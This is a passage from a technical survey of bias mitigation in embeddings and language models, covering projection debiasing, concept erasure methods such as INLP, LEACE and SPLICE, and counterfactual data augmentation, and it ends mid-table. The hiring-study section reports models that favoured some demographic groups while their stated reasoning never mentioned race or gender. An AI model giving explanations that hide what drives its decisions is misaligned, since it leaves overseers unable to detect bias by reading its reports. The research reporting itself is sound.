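A list of male and female word pairs leaves out people who are neither, so equalizing "he" and "she" does not address bias involving singular "they". Stańczak and Augenstein found that most research on gender bias treats gender as binary, although English speakers use "they" and Swedish speakers use "hen" for non-binary people. They warn that binary models can misgender non-binary people or make them invisible.

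Race and religion have no natural pairs of opposites. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) replaced the pairs with larger sets, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". They subtracted each set's average from its members and computed principal components of the results. A single direction is enough to separate two groups, but three groups form a triangle, and two of them may be almost indistinguishable along any single direction. The subspace therefore generally needs at least two dimensions.

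They applied this to embeddings trained on posts by American Reddit users and measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group words and stereotypes. A value of 1 means no association. Hard debiasing raised the average from 0.892 to 0.925 for race and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. Soft debiasing did better than hard debiasing for race, at 0.985, but worse for religion, at 0.894. Because the measure averages over all groups, it can improve even if one group's stereotypes stay the same.

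A gender direction runs from the most male words to the most female. Manzini and colleagues note that a subspace for several groups has no such extremes, so one can tell how biased a word is but not towards which group. They add that their word lists come from American studies and may not suit other countries.

### Gender-neutral GloVe

Instead of correcting finished vectors, one can change how the model learns them. Zhao and colleagues did this with GloVe, which fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together. Their version, GN-GloVe, reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the others. If $w^{(g)}$ is the reserved coordinate and $w^{(a)}$ the rest of the vector, training minimises

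$$J = J_{\text{GloVe}} - 0.8\,\Big|\sum_{w \in M} w^{(g)} - \sum_{w \in F} w^{(g)}\Big| + 0.8 \sum_{w \in N} \big(v \cdot w^{(a)}\big)^2.$$

$J_{\text{GloVe}}$ is the ordinary training objective, $M$ and $F$ are the sets of words that are male and female by definition, and $N$ is the set of neutral words. The middle term pushes male and female words apart in the reserved coordinate. The last term penalises any component of a neutral word's vector along $v$, the average difference between male and female words in the other coordinates.

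Users can then decide whether to keep the gender coordinate. But "doctor" and "housekeeper" still lean towards different genders in that coordinate, so keeping it preserves the stereotype.

Zhao and colleagues trained the embeddings on Wikipedia. The average size of an occupation's component along the he–she direction was 0.080 with ordinary GloVe, 0.052 with GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better at preserving gender where it is part of a word's definition. In a test with four word pairs per question, it picked a pair like waiter–waitress as the best match for he–she 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for ordinary GloVe and 84.1% after hard debiasing.

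They also built a coreference system on each set of vectors. On WinoBias, the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 30.2 points with GloVe to 20.5 with GN-GloVe. Removing the gender coordinate from GN-GloVe reduced it to 16.1, close to the result for hard debiasing. Accuracy on ordinary text dropped by less than one point.

GN-GloVe's main drawback is that it requires training new embeddings, which can take a lot of computation for a large corpus. Zhao and colleagues expected it to work in any language with a list of gendered words. The literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) suggests that neither this method nor hard debiasing would extend easily to languages with grammatical gender, where even words for objects are masculine or feminine.

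### A penalty in the language model

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, applied a similar idea while training a language model. The model was a recurrent network, a design that preceded those of today's chatbots. At each training step, they estimated the bias subspace from the model's current embeddings of gendered pairs and added a penalty to the prediction error:

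$$\lambda \sum_{w \in N} \sum_{j=1}^{k} (w \cdot b_j)^2$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the directions of the subspace, $N$ is the set of embeddings that should be neutral, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. They applied the penalty only to the input embeddings. Penalising the output embeddings as well raised perplexity much more.

The bias scores come from text that the model wrote, about a million words for each setting. A word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency near female words to its frequency near male words, where "near" means within ten words on either side. A neutral word scores zero. The table gives the average absolute score.

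| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in the training text | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Bias without penalty | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Lowest bias with penalty | 0.63 (λ = 0.01) | 0.61 (λ = 0.01) | 0.34 (λ = 0.5) |
| Bias at λ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity without penalty | 62.6 | 67.7 | 118.0 |
| Perplexity at lowest bias | 62.8 | 67.8 | 116.2 |
| Perplexity at λ = 1 | 62.6 | 69.6 | 120.6 |

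A moderate penalty reduced bias by between 13% and 33% with almost no increase in perplexity. On WikiText-2, perplexity rose noticeably once the penalty's weight reached 0.5, and on the CNN/Daily Mail news articles once it reached 0.8. On Penn Treebank, a smaller collection that includes news and computer manuals, perplexity hardly changed at any weight.

With a weight of 1, however, the generated text was more biased than without any penalty on all three corpora. Bordia and Bowman blamed this on unstable training. The result is also consistent with their warning that the network can learn bias in parameters that the penalty does not affect. The penalty's effect also varied between words. On the news articles, a weight of 0.5 moved the score of "lawyer" from −0.47 to −0.10, but that of "leadership" only from −0.74 to −0.68.

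Their published word lists mistakenly include "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female ones. This doesn't affect the subspace, because reversing a difference vector doesn't change the line it lies on. But if they used the same lists to compute the bias scores, words that often occur near "wife" would have scored as too male.

### From words to sentences

Correcting a table of word vectors is not enough for a contextual model like BERT. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, developed SentDebias, which applies the projection to the vector of a whole sentence. It has four steps:

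1. List gendered pairs such as "he" and "she".
2. Find real sentences that contain one of these words, and swap the word to create matched pairs.
3. Run the sentences through the model, subtract each pair's average from its two vectors, and compute the principal components.
4. Subtract the component in this subspace from the vector of every new sentence.

The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. Each average in step 3 must be the average of one pair. The paper's formula instead subtracts the average of all male sentences from each male sentence, and the average of all female sentences from each female sentence, which would remove the difference the method needs to find. Its step-by-step algorithm, however, appears to use pairs.

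SentDebias does not equalize sentence pairs, because nobody can list all the pairs that would need it. Neutral sentences can't all be listed either, so the method also removes gender from sentences like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. Liang and colleagues warn that this could harm tasks with many such sentences.

On six SEAT tests of gender bias, the average absolute effect size for BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.256. With simple templates like "This is a ___" instead of real sentences, it fell only to 0.298. Results varied widely between tests. On the test comparing male and female names on career and family, the effect size went from 0.477 to −0.096. With words like "man" and "woman" in place of names, it went from 0.108 to −0.437, a stronger association than before and in the opposite direction. Results for ELMo, an older contextual model, barely changed. BERT's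 accuracy at classifying film reviews dropped from 92.7% to 89.1%.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, changed the model's weights instead of its output. They collected news sentences that contain either a gendered word or a stereotyped word such as "nurse", and fine-tuned the model on two goals at once. In simplified form, with $E(t)$ for the vector of a stereotyped word $t$ in a sentence and $v(a)$ for the average vector of a gendered word $a$, the loss is

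$$L = 0.2 \sum_{t,\,a} \big(v(a) \cdot E(t)\big)^2 + 0.8 \sum_{w} \big|E(w) - E_{\text{old}}(w)\big|^2.$$

The left sum pushes the vectors of stereotyped words towards right angles with those of gendered words. The right sum keeps the vectors of all words $w$ in the sentences with gendered words close to the originals. The version that worked best does this in every layer.

Hard debiasing removes only the difference between "she" and "he", while this loss makes "nurse" perpendicular to both words, so it also penalises any meaning "nurse" shares with both, such as referring to a person.

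| Model | SEAT effect sizes before | After | Average task score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.68, −0.09, 0.60 | 75.8 | 74.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21, 1.34, 1.01 | 0.51, 0.15, 0.02 | 80.6 | 68.7 |
| ALBERT | 0.30, 0.48, 1.12 | 0.16, 0.02, 0.18 | 79.2 | 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26, 0.31, 0.74 | 0.70, −0.83, −0.66 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16, 0.46, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.10, 0.15 | 72.0 | 73.6 |

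The three SEAT tests cover career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. Bias fell most in RoBERTa and ALBERT, but both also lost about 12 points on language tasks. As a control, Kaneko and Bollegala repeated the procedure with words drawn at random from their lists, and both models lost at least as much. The drop therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the loss of gender information.

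The control also makes the BERT result less impressive, because random words produced most of the improvement. They lowered the average absolute effect size from 0.68 to 0.51, and the proper lists lowered it to 0.46. The pattern was similar in a test of inference, where the model should judge that a sentence about a doctor neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence about a woman. BERT's average probability for this neutral answer was 82.3% originally, 85.8% after training with random words and 87.8% with the proper lists. For RoBERTa, the choice of words clearly mattered on SEAT, where the average effect size was 0.23 with the proper lists and 0.73 with random words.

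### Hidden states of large language models

Researchers now apply the same subtraction to the vectors that a large language model's layers compute for each token as it runs. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) describes a version that removes the bias direction from every vector in the next-to-last layer. This version needs no list of neutral words, but it also affects words that should be gendered. According to the paper, reducing one bias can worsen others.

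The direction may also contain more than gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) examined models that rank documents for a search. In these models, some components that carry gender information also match search terms, so an intervention that targets gender could change search quality.

*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from five layers of two Qwen models that recommended books or films. A measure of bias in the models' internal vectors fell in all three experiments. But the researchers concluded that this direction was not the only source of the differences between recommendations for men and women.

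## What remains in embeddings after a direction is removed

Hard debiasing removes every neutral word's component along the gender direction, so these words show no bias by that measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the method mostly hides the bias, because a word's position relative to other neutral words still shows whether the original embeddings associated it with men or with women.

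### Stereotyped words stay together

Gonen and Goldberg tested hard-debiased word2vec embeddings and GN-GloVe, comparing each with ordinary embeddings trained on the same text. They defined a word's original bias as its component along the he–she direction in the ordinary embeddings. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, like "mother", from most tests.

In one test, an algorithm sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters using only the distances between them. In another, a nonlinear classifier learned the original bias of 1,000 words and predicted that of 4,000 others. A third test measured the correlation between each word's original bias and the number of its nearest neighbours that were originally male-biased.

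| | word2vec | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the cluster that matches their original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours' bias, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

They also repeated three WEAT tests, replacing words like "girl", which both methods handle well, with first names. Male names were still significantly closer to words about career, mathematics and science in both debiased embeddings, though the science result was only barely significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

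The clustering result is weaker evidence of remaining bias than it seems. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-biased included "rookie" and "training camp". Good embeddings should group sports words together regardless of stereotypes. The profession results are stronger evidence, because "nurse" and "receptionist" are neighbours although the jobs have little in common apart from who usually does them.

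### Why the geometry hardly changes

For two vectors $v$ and $w$ of length 1, the cosine is the sum of a gender part and a part from everything else:

$$\cos(v, w) = (v \cdot g)(w \cdot g) + v_{\perp} \cdot w_{\perp}$$

Let $g$ be the unit-length gender direction and $v_{\perp}$ what remains of a word vector $v$ without its gender component. The cosine between two unit-length word vectors $v$ and $w$ is then $(v \cdot g)(w \cdot g) + v_{\perp} \cdot w_{\perp}$, where the first term is the gender part. In the GloVe embeddings that Zhao and colleagues trained, an occupation's gender component averaged 0.08. For two such occupations, the gender part is about 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, so removing it changes their similarity by less than 0.01. Removing it lowers the cosine between "nurse" and "she" much more, because "she" has a large gender component.

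A classifier can recover the original bias if other coordinates correlate with gender. Suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second relates to caring for people, with "nurse" at (0.08, 0.3) and "captain" at (−0.08, −0.3). Debiasing sets the first coordinate to zero for both words, but a classifier can still tell from the sign of the second which word was female-biased.

### Iterative nullspace projection

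Concept erasure means changing representations so that a given class of classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines vectors as guarded with respect to such a class if no classifier in it can do better than always guessing the most common group. Most research is on linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates and compare it with a threshold.

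Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns which directions to remove:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector $w$, which one scales to length 1.
2. Replace each vector $x$ with $x - (x \cdot w)\,w$. The classifier now gives every vector the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

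The second step is the neutralizing step of hard debiasing, applied to a learned direction. The vectors that satisfy $x \cdot w = 0$ make up the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.

After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The words no longer formed male and female clusters, and none of the three WEAT tests with names was significant. Ten rounds reduced the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by hand-picked word pairs such as "she" and "he" only reduced it to 80.7%.

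After the removal, a small neural network still recovered the original bias with 85.0% accuracy. A nonlinear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so failure by one nonlinear classifier doesn't mean the information is gone. The correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the remaining correlation may partly reflect topic, since "chemist" will always be near other science words.

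They also applied INLP to BERT's vectors for the biographies in Bias in Bios, then retrained the occupation classifier. The root mean square of the true positive rate gaps across the 28 occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The procedure used 300 classifiers, each removing one of BERT's 768 dimensions.

Removing so many directions may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that removing only one direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

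### Equal averages

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why removing one direction can be enough. They proved that vectors are guarded against all linear classifiers if and only if every group has the same average vector. Guarded means that no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss (a measure of prediction error), including the usual one for training classifiers.

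One direction of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. Under a convex loss, spreading scores around their average can't reduce the average loss, so the classifier does no better than if every vector were replaced with its group's average. If these averages are all the same, the replaced vectors would be identical, and the classifier couldn't use them to tell the groups apart.

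Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance that they move. For two groups, let $\mu$ be the overall average, $\delta$ the difference between the group averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

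$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\; \delta.$$

Every vector moves parallel to $\delta$, but how far it moves depends on all its coordinates. In an invented example, the group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so $\delta$ is (2, 0).

| Group | Original | First coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
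| Women | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Men | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Men | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods make the groups identical here. Setting the first coordinate to zero gives an average squared change of 2, while LEACE gives 1 because it uses the second coordinate to preserve part of the first.

On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced the combined gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points and the gap rose to 0.158, undoing most of the improvement even though gender was still linearly guarded.

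### What the linear guarantee leaves open

The theorem covers only the loss, so a threshold on a linear score can still separate the groups better than chance. Suppose four men score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four women score 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way would learn nothing from the scores. But labeling positive scores as men and negative scores as women is still correct for six of the eight people. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the averages, and new data may differ slightly.

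A classifier with more than two classes can also reveal the removed attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class linear classifier can't reveal a guarded two-valued attribute. It then gives a four-class counterexample, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), in equal numbers. Both groups average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded, but a classifier that predicts which quadrant a point is in reveals gender perfectly.

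This happens because choosing the highest of several linear scores is not a linear operation. Leakage is therefore possible, but how much occurs in practice depends on whether the classes line up with the groups in this way. Leakage could arise in many ways in an occupation classifier with 28 classes.

Gender can be guarded in a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses alone. This limit matters more for fairness because the gap in true positive rates is measured within each occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this in 2020, so for Bias in Bios they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single occupation. This may be why INLP's gap stayed low after retraining and LEACE's did not.

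He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that one can't have both kinds of protection when the attribute is associated with the task. Suppose 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% are surgeons, while for men the shares are reversed. If women and men have the same average vector within each occupation, say $N$ for nurses and $S$ for surgeons, then the overall averages are

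$$0.9N + 0.1S \ \text{ for women} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1N + 0.9S \ \text{ for men}.$$

These are equal only if $N = S$, in which case no linear classifier can tell nurses from surgeons. One must therefore give up the overall guarantee, the guarantee within occupations, or the ability to predict occupation. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that equalises averages within each class of the task. In a test on chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE.

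### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the other information in the embeddings, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the embeddings could contain the attribute in encrypted form. Researchers have still tried to hide attributes from the nonlinear classifiers that people actually use.

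In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) match the groups' whole distributions instead of just their averages. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for a projection that minimizes a statistical measure of the difference between the distributions. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer generally erases the concept more thoroughly. The version in the table below applies LEACE first. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that transform the vectors with a neural network.

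| Bias in Bios | Accuracy of a neural network at predicting gender | Occupation accuracy | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT vectors | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 |
| LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | not given | 72.7% | 0.104 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so the 50-dimensional version erases gender almost completely by this test. But it lowers occupation accuracy by 25 percentage points. Keeping 350 dimensions reduces accuracy by only seven points and removes a third of the gap. INLP achieved a larger reduction while lowering accuracy by less than six points, but with a linear occupation classifier. The results here are for a neural network, which could use whatever INLP leaves behind.

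In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove an attribute gradually and measure how much useful information is lost along the way. They find that less is lost with embeddings from more capable models, which separate different kinds of information more cleanly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) criticises earlier nonlinear methods for offering only limited guarantees. It proposes learning a representation that is statistically independent of the attribute but can be combined with it to reconstruct the original embedding.

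### Keeping what the task needs

LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible, but even a small change can remove information that a task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second condition. If $z$ is the attribute and $y$ the task label, their method, SPLICE, finds the smallest change that satisfies

$$\text{Cov}(r(x), z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Cov}(r(x), y) = \text{Cov}(x, y).$$

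The first condition is equivalent to equal group averages. The second preserves the linear relationship between the vectors and the task label.

SPLICE was tested on Bias in Bios, where the task was to predict whether a biography was about a professor. The training data varied in how strongly being a professor was associated with being male, and the test data had no such association. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy.

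SPLICE's advantage depends on how the classifier is trained. Holstege and colleagues proved that all methods that remove the same direction lead to identical predictions if one refits a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. SPLICE helps when the classifier is trained with such a penalty, as in this experiment, or isn't retrained. It can't also hide gender among people with the same task label if gender and the label are associated, which follows from He and colleagues' proof.

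SPLICE can make a difference at a language model's last layer because that layer usually stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues measured how Llama 3 8B chose between "he" and "she" after mentions of professions. They used an existing dataset that rates each profession on stereotypical gender (plumber is high and nurse is low) and factual gender (waiter is high and waitress is low). A one-unit increase in the stereotype rating multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 originally, 0.88 after LEACE and 0.82 after SPLICE, where 1 would mean no effect. For the factual rating, the multipliers were 19.0, 7.7 and 13.4. SPLICE therefore preserved more of the factual distinction than LEACE, though in two Llama 2 models it made the distinction stronger than it was originally.

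### Erasure without group labels

All these methods need to know which group each training example belongs to, but organisations often lack this information or are not legally allowed to collect it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses people's descriptions of themselves instead. Its method, H-SAL, finds the directions in which the vectors of people's posts and profiles vary together most strongly, and removes the top 50.

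They tested H-SAL on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with classifiers that predict whether an answer will be rated helpful. On Stack Overflow, the site for programmers, H-SAL reduced the gap in true positive rates between countries from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points. A similar method that used country labels reduced it to 3.4. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1% with H-SAL and to 66.8% with the label-based method. Removing 50 random directions left the gap at 10.8, so the choice of directions matters. H-SAL also removed more directions than the label-based method, which could account for part of its larger reduction in the gap.

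The results were weaker for gender, which the researchers inferred from display names. The gap narrowed by 0.4 to 1.5 points on three sites and widened from 0.3 to 1.5 points on Stack Overflow. Even before erasure, the classifiers in these tests were right only 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the gender results provide little evidence either way. The method also depends on people writing profiles that reveal something relevant.

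### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this approach to the vectors inside large language models. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

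With a simple prompt, interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The careers page included language about diversity, but the gaps were about as large without it.

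Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding eliminated the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Reading the explanations would therefore not have revealed the bias.

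To edit a model, Karvonen and Marks first computed its average internal vectors for prompts about Black and about white people, using a separate set of artificial examples. They scaled the difference to get a direction $u$ of length 1, and let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. While the model ran, they changed every token's vector $v$ in every layer to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

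and did the same for gender. Hard debiasing would set the component along $u$ to zero, whereas this sets it to the midpoint. The difference matters, because setting it to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

In the four edited open models, the gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit worked even when the résumé had no name and only a college affiliation, such as Georgetown or Howard University, a historically Black institution, suggested the candidate's race. The edited models still received the instructions not to discriminate, so the experiment measures only what editing adds to prompting.

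On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 percentage points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is better evidence than a lower score on an association test, because the experiment measured decisions. But editing requires access to a model's internal vectors, which customers of commercial models generally don't have. The experiment also covered only two races and two genders, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. Adding realistic details exposed the bias, so the edit would need testing with an employer's actual prompts. It would also need testing on newer models.

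### Harm or risk?

Gonen and Goldberg worried about how a later system might use the information left in embeddings. A résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to favour words associated with men, even if its input contains no names or pronouns. On this view, recoverable information is a risk, and the harm occurs when a system uses it.

He and colleagues consider cases where the disclosure itself is the problem. A hospital might share vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can build a system to detect a collapsed lung. If a recipient can infer from the vectors that a patient had a chest tube, they have revealed past invasive treatment, even if no one uses that information to make a decision. The same argument would apply to text embeddings that reveal a writer's sexual orientation.

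For fairness in decisions, the evidence favours treating recoverable information as a risk. After LEACE, gender was linearly guarded in the biographies, yet the refitted occupation classifier still had most of its original gap. Karvonen and Marks nearly eliminated the gaps in hiring decisions without trying to remove everything the models had learned about race and gender. Some information is also unavoidable. In the example with nurses and surgeons, anyone who knows a person's occupation can guess their gender with 90% accuracy if there are equal numbers of women and men, so vectors that prevented this would be useless for predicting occupation. An employer should therefore test the hiring decisions themselves, while a hospital that shares its vectors also needs to test what recipients can infer from them.

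## Counterfactual data augmentation and its comparison with debiased embeddings

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the text that a model learns from, whereas hard debiasing and concept erasure change vectors that the model has already learned. Lu and colleagues proposed CDA in 2018 and compared it with hard debiasing in three neural systems.

For each training text, CDA adds a copy with every gendered word replaced by its counterpart, such as "she" for "he" or "mother" for "father". The copy keeps the original's label. If $D$ is the set of training texts $x$ with labels $y$, and $c(x)$ is the swapped text, the new training set is

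$$D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

In coreference resolution, the label shows which expressions refer to the same entity. "The doctor ran because he is late" and its copy with "she" have the same label, because the pronoun refers to the doctor in both. A language model needs no labels, so the copies are just added to its training text.

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses a different method with a confusingly similar name, "counterfactually augmented data", in which people edit a text just enough to change its correct label, for instance by turning a positive film review into a negative one. CDA instead changes the group mentioned in the text and keeps the label.

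### Why balanced counts should help

Suppose that "doctor" occurs 80 times with "he" and 20 times with "she" in the training text. The gender-swapped copies contain 20 cases with "he" and 80 with "she", so after augmentation "doctor" occurs 100 times with each pronoun and no longer helps to predict which one appears.

The effect on training is easy to calculate. A language model learns by reducing its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct word. If it has only the word "doctor" to go on and gives "he" a probability of $q$, its loss on the original text is

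$$-0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1 - q).$$

The loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and reaches its minimum of 0.50 at $q = 0.8$, so training pushes the model toward the stereotype. On the augmented text, both weights are 0.5. The loss is still 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ but rises to 0.92 at $q = 0.8$, so the same training algorithm pushes the model away from the stereotype.

Lu and colleagues measured bias repeatedly during training and found the pattern this calculation predicts. In both a coreference system and a language model, bias grew as the loss fell, but it grew much less with CDA. In the language model trained with the simplest kind of swap, bias rose at first and then fell almost to zero.

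CDA may be especially useful when training makes rare combinations harder to learn. Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the updates. They fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model, and compared the toxicity of its continuations of prompts about women and about men. The gap was 0.016 without differential privacy and 0.052 to 0.087 with it. They suspect that the noise obscures the examples that contradict a stereotype, because there are fewer of them. CDA makes these examples as common as the stereotypical ones, and it reduced the added bias. But the toxicity gap was largest at the weakest privacy setting, which adds the least noise, so their explanation is probably incomplete.

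### One-sided, two-sided and substitution

Researchers use the swapped text in three ways, with different effects on the counts for "doctor".

| Version | Text used for training | With "he" | With "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Originals | 80 | 20 |
| Two-sided | Originals and swapped copies | 100 | 100 |
| One-sided | Swapped copies only | 20 | 80 |
| Substitution | Each document swapped with probability 1/2 | 50 on average | 50 on average |

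Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, tried the first two versions on BERT and ALBERT. They further trained a finished model, which had already learned from the originals, on the one-sided version. This changed the bias scores more than the two-sided version did, but sometimes reversed the bias, probably because the counts in the swapped copies are as unbalanced as those in the originals, so the result depends on stopping at the right time. The two-sided version avoids this problem, but they trained the model from scratch with it, which took 36 hours for the large BERT on a cluster of Google's AI chips.

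Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, proposed substitution because duplicated text has odd statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, and hardly any word occurs just once. They could not predict how this would affect embeddings, so they preferred to avoid it. Substitution also keeps the corpus at its original size, which makes training faster. The program swaps whole documents so that a person doesn't change gender halfway through. However, the counts balance only on average, which may matter for words that occur in few documents.

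### Coreference systems

Lu and colleagues measured bias with their matched-pair score, which was 0.035 in the earlier "doctor" and "nurse" example. For coreference, they used 20 templates like "The [occupation] cried because he was sad" and measured how strongly a system linked the occupation to each pronoun. These link scores use a different scale from the log probabilities in the example, so the numbers are much larger.

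The first system, which Lee and colleagues published in 2017, keeps its word embeddings fixed during training. Its bias score fell from 3.00 to 2.03 with hard-debiased embeddings, 1.03 with CDA and 0.51 with both. Accuracy hardly changed, with F1 between 67.1 and 67.4 in all four cases. The combination probably worked best because this system can learn bias from both its embeddings and its labelled training text.

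The second system, by Clark and Manning, adjusts its embeddings as it learns the task, so one can debias them before training, after training, or both. The "signed bias" in the table is the average without absolute values, and is positive when the system favours "he".

| Embeddings debiased | CDA | Bias | Signed bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 2.95 | 2.74 | 69.1 |
| Before training | No | 2.50 | 2.24 | 68.8 |
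| After training | No | 0.90 | 0.14 | 66.0 |
| Both times | No | 1.38 | −0.54 | 66.5 |
| Never | Yes | 0.93 | 0.07 | 69.0 |
| Before training | Yes | 0.72 | 0.39 | 68.5 |
| After training | Yes | 2.03 | −2.03 | 66.1 |
| Both times | Yes | 2.89 | −2.89 | 65.9 |

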